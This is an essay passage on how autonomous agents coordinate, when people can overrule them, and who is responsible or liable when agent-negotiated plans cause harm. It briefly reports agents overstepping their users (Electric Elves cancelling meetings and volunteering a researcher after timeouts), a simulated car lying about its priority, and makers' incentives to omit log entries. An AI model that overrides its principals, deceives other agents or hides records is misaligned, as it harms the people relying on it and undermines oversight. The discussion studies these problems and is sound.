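In the intersection protocol described earlier, car L turns left after getting permission from car P, and we can calculate how late P's driver can safely withdraw that permission. Suppose L approaches at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If it takes half a second for a cancellation to arrive and the brakes to respond, L travels another 5 metres. P's driver can safely withdraw permission until L is 15 metres from the intersection, or one and a half seconds before it would enter.

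After the deadline, P's agent should keep the car out until L has crossed. It can still let the driver brake, because stopping doesn't break the promise, but it would have to ignore the accelerator for a few seconds. This loss of control could occasionally prevent a driver from escaping another danger. As a compromise, the agent could resist the pedal at first but give way if the driver pushes hard, though some drivers would then push hard out of impatience.

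Anyone who withdraws late from a joint plan also needs a fallback that is safe whatever the other side does. Cars can often stop, but an airliner cannot, and levelling off is safe only if the other aircraft has moved out of the way. A pilot who wants to choose a different direction therefore has to do so practically as soon as the advisory comes.

### How long an agent should wait for its principal

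A deadline also raises the question of what the agent should do if its principal doesn't answer in time. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software agents that a research group at the University of Southern California used every day. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could order lunch, volunteer its user to give a talk and work with the other Fridays to reschedule meetings.

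The first version learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues sometimes sat in a meeting room while Friday waited for an answer that never came. The researchers then added a rule that Friday should act on its own after five minutes. This led to new mistakes:

- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director.
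- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with *transfer-of-control strategies*. Such a strategy is a planned sequence of steps that determines who may decide and for how long, and it can include changes to the joint plan that buy more time. For example, Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, and decide for itself if there is still no answer. Without any postponement, the expected value of a strategy is

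∫ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of that decision, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of keeping everyone waiting until then. Postponing has a cost of its own but reduces the cost of waiting.

A simplified example shows why no single strategy is always best. Suppose Friday has to tell the others whether its user will attend a meeting. The user's answer is always right and is worth 10 points. Friday's guess is worth an average of 4 points for a routine meeting but −10 for an important one, because wrongly cancelling it would do so much harm. In any five minutes, the user has a 60% chance of answering if they are at their desk and a 10% chance if they are away. Keeping the others waiting loses 2 points for the first five minutes, and the loss doubles with each further five minutes. Postponing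 the meeting by 15 minutes also loses 2 points, but nobody has to wait meanwhile.

| Strategy | At desk, routine meeting | Away, routine meeting | Away, important meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide at once | 4.0 | 4.0 | −10.0 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 5.6 | 2.6 | −10.0 |
| Postpone, ask, then decide after 15 minutes | 7.6 | 3.6 | −6.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 0 | Unlimited loss | Unlimited loss |

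If the user is at their desk, postponing gives a 93.6% chance of an answer, so its value is 0.936 × 10 + 0.064 × 4 − 2 = 7.6. If the user is away, an answer is so unlikely that Friday should decide a routine question at once. For the important meeting, a single one-hour postponement would raise the chance of an answer to 72% and be worth up to about 11 points. One long delay can therefore be much better than a series of short ones, which in one case moved a meeting almost 50 times.

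The new version used this kind of calculation to choose a strategy, and switched strategies when the user moved, for example from an office to outside the building. Friday asked its user most often when changing the joint plan would be moderately disruptive. If a change would cause little disruption, Friday could risk making it alone, and if it would be very disruptive, Friday could confidently leave the plan as it was.

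Users could also overrule Friday in advance by setting firm limits. Some forbade it from moving meetings to lunchtime. One rule required Friday to consult its user five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether the user would attend. This kept the decision with the user when other people were relying on it.

Ten people used the system, which monitored nearly 700 meetings, between June and December 2000. For most users, about half the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. Its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving early in case Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting.

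This evidence from daily use is encouraging, but it comes from a small group that included the system's developers, and all the agents served the same team. An agent working for a rival might postpone a meeting just to put pressure on the other side. The stakes were also low, since a bad decision about a meeting wastes time but does not risk a collision between aircraft.

### What keeping the last word costs

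People may want to make the final decision even when a machine would do better without them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 243 people who played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, and only they knew what each colour was worth to them. Players took turns proposing trades, and a trade went ahead only if another player accepted it.

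Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On each turn, players could also choose to act without help.

| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Estimated share of the possible group gain |
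| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 53.7% |
| Adviser | 44% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62.1% |

Players most often preferred the adviser, and many said they liked staying in control. But groups with access to the adviser gained hardly more than groups without AI, while groups with the delegate gained about eight percentage points more. Judging by these figures, players lost most of the AI's potential benefit by keeping the final decision for themselves.

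Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players with an adviser changed 29% of the offers it suggested, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with a coach changed only 31% of their draft offers after it commented on them. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their original answer 96% of the time.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The delegate's advantage over no AI was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.10), and the figures without AI came from an earlier experiment. Groups with the delegate also did better than simulated groups of only AI agents, which achieved 59.5%, even though players used the delegate for only about half of their offers. Unless people and delegates complement each other, chance probably accounts for part of the gain.

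The trades also fit the explanation poorly. Accepted offers made with AI help created almost the same joint gain with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The main difference was in the offers people made on their own, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that good offers from delegates improved the whole market, but they acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play without the delegate. Time pressure may also have mattered, because the AI took over ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice.

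The experiment also covered only the safest kind of override. Players changed an offer before anyone had accepted it, so the worst result was a poorer trade. An eight-point loss might be reasonable in return for control over one's own belongings, but we can infer little from it about the harm of overruling an agreement that someone else is already acting on.

Zhu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a compromise in which the agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless its principal objects within a set time. This should suit the sale of a bicycle, where an hour's wait does little harm, provided the seller knows that the deal isn't final until the hour is up. If people feel they have to check every decision, though, they lose much of the benefit of delegating. The compromise would not work at a merge, where there is no time to object.

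## Who answers for an outcome that two machines settled

When Ben takes back a gap that his agent granted, other people can at least ask him why. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody overrules a joint plan because the people whose agents made it don't know it exists.

Suppose the museum's two telepresence robots, which come from different companies, meet in a corridor too narrow for both. Léa is steering one from Lyon, and Kenta the other from Osaka. Kenta's robot proposes that Léa's back up two metres into a doorway, and Léa's robot accepts. Neither operator sees the messages. A woman behind Léa's robot is walking away from it, and the robot has learned from months in the museum that people walking away usually keep going. But she stops and steps back to look at a painting, and the robot can't brake in time. It knocks her over, and she breaks her wrist.

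### Causing, blaming, explaining and paying

Both robots helped cause the injury. The woman did too, by stepping back, but she did nothing wrong. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they helped cause it and acted wrongly without a good excuse.

*Accountability* means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, such as public criticism or having to withdraw the robots. The museum's director could be accountable for the accident without being to blame for it. *Liability*, the legal duty to compensate, may fall on yet another party, such as an insurer that had nothing to do with the robots.

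In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that debates about AI often leave unclear which kind of responsibility is at issue. They add a kind that applies before anything goes wrong, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. Each kind can be missing on its own. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, even if the diagnosis is correct and there is nothing to blame anyone for.

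### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. Applied to the corridor, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Léa and Kenta had neither control nor foresight.
3. The companies that made the robots had neither, because Léa's robot changed its behaviour after it left the factory.
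4. Nobody else had them either.
5. It is therefore not fair to blame anybody.

To support the first premise, Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician, or anyone else.

The second premise needs some defence, because operators normally accept responsibility for a machine by switching it on. According to Matthias, they do so because the manual describes what to expect. We hold the person who lit a candle responsible if it burns down a house, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. No manual could have described what Léa's robot would agree to with another company's robot.

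For the third premise, Matthias describes a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker can't remove them all in advance.

This third premise seems the weakest. The maker of Léa's robot could foresee accidents of this kind, though not this particular one. Suppose the maker lets the robot reverse whenever it estimates at least a 99.9% chance that the way will be clear. Even if the estimates are accurate, a robot that reverses near people ten times a day might find somebody in its way as often as once every hundred days. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote because it is no guarantee against errors. But we do blame people for taking risks, such as speeding past a school, even when they don't know who in particular might be hurt.

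The argument also proves less than it may seem to. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the first premise is much more plausible for blame than for the duty to explain or pay. We can reasonably expect a company to explain an injury it didn't foresee, and Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as ways for society to share the cost of accidents.

### What the second machine adds

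If only one robot were involved, an investigator could start with its maker. With two, the maker of Kenta's robot can say that its robot only made a proposal, which the other could refuse. The maker of Léa's robot can reply that its robot reversed only because Kenta's robot asked it to. Both statements are true. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes a similar "circle of blame" between the developers and owners of two cars that collide.

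Naumov and Tao count a decider as responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Kenta's robot could have offered to be the one to back up, and Léa's robot could have refused, so both are responsible. They prove that if two deciders act in turn and see each other's moves, the only way to rule out shared responsibility is to make one of them a "dictator" that can bring about any outcome alone.

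By Smith's test, both sides must select the final agreement, so either could have prevented it, and they always share responsibility for it. The museum could avoid this by letting the robot with the lower serial number decide which one backs up, but then the other would only be following that robot's decision.

If the robots act at the same moment, there may instead be nobody who could have prevented the outcome. Suppose each picks a side of a wider corridor without knowing the other's choice, and they collide. Neither had a move that was certain to prevent the collision. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) explains that some researchers use "responsibility gap" for group decisions like this, for which no single member can be held responsible. A gap in this sense can arise between two very simple machines that never learn.

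### Who might be to blame after all

One reply is that whoever decided to let the robots make deals and reverse among the public can be blamed for taking that risk. Léa is a poor candidate, since she thought she was borrowing a camera on wheels and didn't know it negotiated. The museum is a better one if it knew what the robots could do. But if it had checked them carefully and had good reason to think them safe, its decision was reasonable and there is still nobody to blame. This reply also means that blame doesn't depend on the injury, because another museum that took the same risk but injured nobody would deserve just as much blame.

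We could also look at whose job it was to prevent the accident. Each company may have tested its own robot thoroughly, while nobody had the job of testing the two together. The museum put both robots in the same corridor, so it seems the natural choice for that job.

It is fair to blame a person for failing in a role only if they had the means to carry it out. A company's terms of use might require Léa to watch behind the robot at all times, although her screen shows only what is ahead. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, warn that car manufacturers could use such clauses to shift responsibility to users. They argue that people who have no fair opportunity to meet an obligation are less to blame for failing to meet it.

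A third possibility is to divide responsibility between the parties. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) shows how to calculate each party's share when two automated vehicles reach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first vehicle would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance.

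| Who fails to brake | Probability of a crash |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Only the first vehicle | 0.6 |
| Only the second vehicle | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first vehicle's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if the other vehicle brakes, and 0.8 if it doesn't. Mu and Najib average the two to get the first vehicle's share of responsibility, 0.64 (its Shapley value). The second vehicle's failure adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The first vehicle has the larger share because it was better able to stop. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that braking could not have removed.

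In the corridor, the robot reverses only if one side proposes this and the other accepts. Neither action has any effect without the other, so the formula gives each robot half. It would still do so if Kenta's robot had detected that the woman was about to step back and its maker had programmed it to withhold such information, though that would surely make the maker more to blame. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Their method divides up what the machines contributed, and we still have to decide which people answer for each share.

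Finally, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Society accepts such collapses, and could accept similar failures from AI if its makers reduce the risk as far as technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed.

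This is convincing if the museum and both companies took every reasonable precaution. In that case the woman was unlucky, though someone should still explain what happened and pay for her treatment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. There is also no long record of rival companies' robots negotiating in corridors to compare this case with.

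I would therefore not be accurate to treat the gap as inevitable.

 It depends on what the museum and the companies did before the robots met.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics pointed out that a person who merely approves a machine's decisions may have too little time or information to control anything. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control that is meaningful, which Mecacci and colleagues restate:

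- *Tracking:* the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones.
- *Tracing:* at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands it well enough, and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the robot or approve each deal, so the fact that Léa and Kenta knew nothing about this one doesn't by itself mean that either condition failed. The robots' behaviour responded to both operators' wish to get past, but less well to the woman's interest in not being hit, because it depended on her continuing to walk. To meet the tracing condition, somebody would have had to know that the two robots might agree to reverse near people, and accept responsibility for that. If each company understood only its own robot, the tracing condition was not met.

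The two conditions are therefore more useful for preventing a gap than for closing one afterwards. They require the museum to appoint someone who understands how the robots behave together, but they don't make anyone blameworthy for an accident that happened before the appointment.

### What coordination costs in city traffic

Mecacci and colleagues apply the idea to streets that automated cars share with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They start from three strategies described by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, each of which makes coordination easier but has drawbacks.

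| Strategy | Example | What it may cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated cars imitate people | Cars exceed the speed limit where most drivers do | Safety, democracy, accountability |
| People adapt to automated cars | Speed limiters, or wearable devices that buzz to warn pedestrians | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| People handle the difficult encounters | The car hands control back to its driver | Safety, innovation, free time during the journey |

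The first strategy is a problem for democracy because manufacturers, rather than legislators, would decide which traffic laws to relax. The second is unfair to pedestrians, who would have to change their behaviour for cars they never chose. The third is risky because drivers who have not been paying attention may take over badly.

Mecacci and colleagues suggest combining the strategies and sketch how this could work at a zebra crossing. They list the people involved in order, with pedestrians first, then the cars' users, the cars' designers and the road authority. The system serves the first group whose wishes are compatible with those of the groups after it. If a pedestrian is crossing lawfully, the car stops, and the system takes control from a driver who tries to keep going. If a pedestrian stands in the road only to hold up traffic, the car's user may honk or steer carefully around them,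 but the system still prevents the car from hitting them.

This is only a sketch, and it would be hard for the car to carry out, because someone blocking traffic for fun may look much like someone who has dropped their keys. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge that the approach doesn't remove every drawback, and that pedestrians might need training to deal with automated traffic.

### Replaying a log

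Deciding who should answer for the accident also requires a record of what the robots did. Jansen suggests that researchers develop ways to identify whether an agent's behaviour came from a safety constraint, the user's policy, inferred human behaviour or a negotiated compromise. Here is an invented log from Léa's robot, with these causes added.

| Seconds | Entry | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | Corridor too narrow to pass; stops | Safety constraint |
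| 0.3 | Receives proposal to back up two metres | – |
| 0.4 | Setting is "give way if the delay is under ten seconds" | User's policy |
| 0.5 | Person behind is walking away; 99.95% chance that the way will be clear | Inferred human behaviour |
| 0.6 | Accepts proposal and starts to reverse | Negotiated compromise |
| 3.1 | Person steps back; brakes | Safety constraint |
| 3.4 | Contact | – |

If the log is replayed with the estimate at 0.5 seconds changed from 99.95% to 99%, the estimate falls below the 99.9% limit, so the robot refuses and proposes that Kenta's robot back up instead. If Kenta's robot agrees and the way behind it is clear, nobody gets hurt. The estimate therefore affected the outcome.

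But so did other entries. The woman would also have been safe if the setting had been "never give way", or if Kenta's robot had offered to back up in the first place. A replay can identify several causes without showing which involved a mistake. The labels can mislead too. If Léa never changed the setting from the company's default, "user's policy" describes a choice the company made.

The maker of Léa's robot also can't complete this replay alone. It can show that its own robot would have refused, but it needs the other company's software to find out what Kenta's robot would have done next.

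### Recording how each agent decides

Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision‑Making*, propose a framework called Caesar, after the Roman ruler whom a group of senators killed together. An agent built this way puts each request through three layers of checks:

1. Does the request fit the agent's built-in ethical rules?
2. Does it fit the agent's settings for safety, security and privacy?
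3. How far should the agent trust the sender, given the other checks and their past dealings?

The agent can store the result from each layer, so investigators can see why it agreed. In the corridor case, they might find that the request to reverse broke no ethical rule, narrowly met the safety setting, and came from a robot that had always been reliable. They would then look at the safety setting first. If the robots also sign their messages digitally, the maker of Kenta's robot can't deny that the proposal came from its robot.

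Frasheri and colleagues simulated five cars at an intersection where a car could claim priority, as an ambulance would. Across 800 runs of each scenario, a car that lied about its priority arrived sooner on average and delayed the others, including a car with genuine priority. The other cars could record such claims and eventually notice inconsistencies. The simulation shows how much harm a lying car can do, but it does not show that Caesar would catch one. Frasheri and colleagues stress that Caesar is not a generic solution to the accountability problem.

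### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents have a similar problem when a shared task fails and they have to find the cause in a long transcript. *DCFA (2026)* looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant (2026)* looks for the earliest point after which failure was inevitable. In the corridor, the first definition might pick out the estimate at 0.5 seconds, or even the proposal from Kenta's robot if we count that as a mistake. The second picks out the moment, about two and a half seconds after the estimate, when the robot could no longer stop in time. The choice of definition can therefore affect which company looks responsible.

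Finding the right step is also hard in practice. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, a language model that only read the transcript named the right agent in 53% of one set of cases, but the right step in only 19%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems (2026)* explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times, and picking any of its steps is enough to identify it.

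*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the events instead of asking a model to judge them. The method goes back to one step, lets the agent decide again, and repeats this many times to see how often the outcome is still bad. It needs many repeats because a language model may respond differently to the same input. Shah then looks for the last step at which deciding again could still have prevented the failure. If a customer-service agent pays a refund it shouldn't, for example, that step is usually the decision to pay, not the payment itself.

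Shah's method found the right steps in small artificial examples with known causes. An encounter in a corridor is harder to rerun, because nobody can know exactly what the woman would have done if the robot had moved differently.

### What logs cannot settle

These methods assume that the record is honest and complete. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) object in *HANSARD* that "the record is produced by the suspects". Each maker controls its own robot's log and has a reason to leave out anything embarrassing. *HANSARD* proposes separate recorders that the agents cannot influence and that number every entry, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

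They also limit what each kind of evidence can support. A single protected log is enough to describe what it recorded. A claim about what caused the harm needs replays as well, and naming the person or company behind it also needs independent records from more than one organisation. The museum would have to arrange all this before an accident. HANSARD is an unbuilt design, and its cost is unknown.

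Even good records can make everyone look innocent. Suppose three companies' servers each approved the reversal, and any one approval would have been enough. Each company could truthfully say that the accident would have happened without its server. To expose this, Sardianos and colleagues compare the harm prevented by removing all the agents with the total prevented by removing them one at a time:

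(harm prevented by removing all − sum of harm prevented by removing each) / harm prevented by removing all.

For the three servers this is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, which means the harm came from the combination. For the two robots it is (1 − 2) / 1 = −1, because removing either one would have prevented the accident.

None of these numbers measures blame. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's own judgements. A log can show that Léa's robot reversed on an estimate of 99.95% when its limit was 99.9%, but not whether that limit was careful enough for a corridor full of people looking at paintings, or whether the museum should have told Léa that her robot could make deals.

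## Who is liable in law

A court can decide who has to pay without deciding who is morally to blame. If Tom's agent agrees to buy Sara's bicycle, the legal question is whether Tom now owes her the money. If two cars agree on who goes first and then collide, the question is who compensates the injured. Laws have covered the first situation for more than 25 years, but legislators wrote most of the rules for the second without negotiating machines in mind.

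### Contracts that nobody read

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". In a federal statute covering trade between states and with other countries, the U.S. Congress barred courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

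These laws treat the program as a tool, and people are generally liable for what they do with their tools. This approach suited the 1990s, when a carmaker's computer might order parts from a supplier's computer within limits that both companies had programmed.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide, which explains how to attribute an automated system's action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, such as a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever uses the system to take such actions, even if the outcome was unexpected.

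Under these rules, the deals in Project Deal's real market could well be contracts, even though no employee approved them individually, because the participants knew they would exchange the goods their agents agreed on. A court would care much more about whether colleagues in an office experiment meant to create legal obligations than about the lack of human approval for each deal.

### Whose knowledge counts

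A buyer can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the seller knew about the mistake. This rule is hard to apply when two programs make the contract, because neither knows anything in the ordinary sense. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades.

Quoine ran a trading platform, and B2C2 was a company that traded on it by computer. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's program sold ether for about 10 bitcoins each, around 250 times the market price. It happened in several steps:

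1. Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to some of its systems, so its own program could not read outside prices and stopped placing new orders.
2. As orders ran out, the platform began closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money. To do so, it bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set a price of 10 bitcoins for occasions when there were too few orders to calculate one. B2C2's program was therefore offering ether at that price, and the platform accepted.

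Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because its agreement with Quoine made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake.

The majority held that a contract existed as soon as one program accepted the other's offer. They judged B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. The period has to include the time after programming because somebody might discover a mistake then and let the program keep running to profit from it.

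The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the price, and had set out to exploit this. The court accepted that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. It also found that the customers were mistaken about how reliably the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost on this point.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. According to the Singapore Law Review, he thought a court could set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found the mistake obvious. His view makes more sense to people who think automation should not remove a protection they would have had when dealing with a person. A human trader offered 250 times the market price would probably have asked why.

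The majority reasoned that both sides had chosen to trade without a final human check, so the court shouldn't add one afterwards. This makes trades more certain but gives programmers little reason to think about who might suffer from an extreme price. The "should have known" part of the test limits the problem, though it would also have required B2C2 to have acted unconscionably.

It is unclear whether the reasoning in *Quoine* applies to language models. The court stressed that both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so it could trace a price back to the person who programmed it. If a language model sets a price of €900 for a phone, there may be no person who chose that number. A court could look at the developer who trained the model or the user who instructed it, but it is possible that neither thought about phones. UNCITRAL considered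 adding a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the matter to judges.

### When an agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose Tom authorises a program to pay up to €100 for Sara's bicycle, and it agrees to pay €130. If a human representative had done this, Tom would normally have to pay only if he had given Sara reason to believe that the representative could agree to that price. Otherwise, Sara might have a claim against the representative. She can't sue the program, because it isn't a legal person, and it has no money to pay her.

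Under the Model Law, the €130 offer counts as Tom's own. But countries can adopt an optional article that prevents Sara from relying on the offer if Tom could not reasonably have expected it and she knew or should have known that he didn't expect it.

| What Tom's agent does | Should Sara have known? | Likely result under the optional article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offers €130 without mentioning a limit | No | Tom has to pay |
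| Offers €13,000 for the same bicycle | Yes | Tom does not have to pay |
| Sends Sara its €100 limit, then offers €130 | Probably | Tom probably does not have to pay |

A secret limit therefore gives Tom little protection against Sara. Disclosing it would protect him better but would weaken his bargaining position. As a compromise, a platform could hold the limit and block any deal that exceeds it, without showing it to Sara.

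The first condition could also become harder to meet. In the simulated negotiations described earlier, a weaker agent sometimes sold below its principal's minimum. If such failures are well known, a seller may struggle to argue that one could not have been expected.

Without the optional article, Tom would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Some US rules protect people who make an error while dealing with somebody else's program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. They apply only if the buyer had no chance to correct the error, reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. These rules cover only human errors, so they wouldn't help Tom if his own agent got the price wrong.

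Tom might recover the extra €30 from the company that supplied his agent, depending on their contract and on consumer law. The Model Law does not cover that relationship. If he had bought the bicycle online from a business in the European Union, he could usually return it within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right does not apply to purchases from a private seller like Sara.

### Do the legal frameworks exist?

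Contract law already covers some deals that AI models make for people, so Anthropic overstated the gap when it wrote, in its report on Project Deal, that the policy and legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet". US courts don't need a new statute to enforce a sale between two programs. Internationally, UNCITRAL (2026) lists six of its texts on electronic commerce, the oldest from 1996. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted that first text, and describes a new template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the later ones.

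But these rules mostly stop people from escaping a deal because a machine made it. They don't determine how loyal an agent must be to its user, whether it must reveal which model it runs on, or how far it may bluff. General laws on fraud, consumer protection and data still apply, and the Model Law confirms that using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from them. Still, a person whose agent simply bargains badly may have no remedy. Anthropic's statement is much more accurate about these problems than about whether the deals are binding.

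### Who answers for an automated vehicle

Road accidents raise a different difficulty, because the injured person usually has no contract with anyone involved. Britain, Germany and the US states make different people liable for a driverless car.

| Place | Who compensates an injured person | Who answers for the way the car drives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great Britain | The car's insurer, which can then recover from others who are liable | The company that obtained approval for the car, or a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge |
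| Germany | The car's keeper, through compulsory insurance | The keeper, the manufacturer and a technical supervisor, each with separate duties |
| US states | Usually whoever was negligent or made a defective product | The manufacturer, the owner of the driving system or the system itself, depending on the state |

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the approval scheme and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, although that person must still take over when the car issues a valid request. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets an injured person claim compensation from the insurer if the car caused or partly caused the accident while driving itself. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have had little chance to apply this scheme.

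Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the keeper of a driverless car (usually its owner) is liable for injuries caused by operating it, whether or not the keeper was careless, as was already the rule for other cars. The keeper's liability for death and injury is limited to €10 million per accident, twice the usual amount. The keeper must also store data about the car, including how well its communications were working, which would be useful evidence if a negotiation failed.

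US states differ most in how they treat traffic offences by driverless cars. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator for this purpose, while Florida treats the system itself as the operator. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Who pays for an injury still depends mainly on each state's ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

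### People who supervise from a distance

Germany requires each driverless car to have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off its driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car suggests when it can't continue by itself. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. A supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre can be liable, and the keeper's insurance must cover this liability. German law presumes that a human driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but this presumption doesn't appear to extend to supervisors.

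Remote staff have more control when they steer the vehicle themselves, as the supervisor of the Serve delivery robot was doing when a Waymo hit it. Ordinary negligence law would probably treat staff who steer much like drivers, and their employer would usually also have to pay for their carelessness at work. In Britain, the immunity for people in the driving seat does not protect somebody who steers from an office.

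Léa, who steered the museum's robot from Lyon, was a customer, so the museum would not automatically have to pay for her mistakes. It could be liable for its own if it let unsafe robots reverse among visitors. The woman who broke her wrist might also have a claim against the robots' makers.

### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective products. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A car sold in 2025 may come under the new rules if a later software update changes it substantially.

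EU countries must write the directive into national law, and the deadline is also 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in 2025. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there generally cannot sue a private manufacturer under the directive itself, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

Injured people still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Several changes matter for negotiating machines:

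- Software counts as a product, including when it comes as a download or online service.
- When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to disprove this.
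- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The second change would make it hard for a carmaker to defend itself by saying that it tested only its own vehicle, because if the car is meant to negotiate with other makes, their delays and lost messages are foreseeable. The fourth could help someone who has two incompatible logs and can't afford an expert to reconstruct what the cars did.

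### One lost message

Suppose two driverless cars from different makers meet at a junction in Germany. Car L needs to turn left across the path of car P, and P grants it eight seconds to cross. Halfway across, L stops for a pedestrian and sends a request for five more seconds, which never arrives. After the eight seconds, P treats the junction as free and drives in. A parked van hides L until it is too late for P to brake, and the crash injures Mia, a passenger in L.

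P's log shows that it received no request, and L's log shows that it sent one. Both are correct. Mia can make several claims.

| Whom Mia can sue | Basis | What she must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The keepers of L and P, or their insurers | Liability for operating a vehicle | That the operation of the vehicle caused her injury |
| The makers of L and P | Product liability | That the car was defective and the defect caused her injury |
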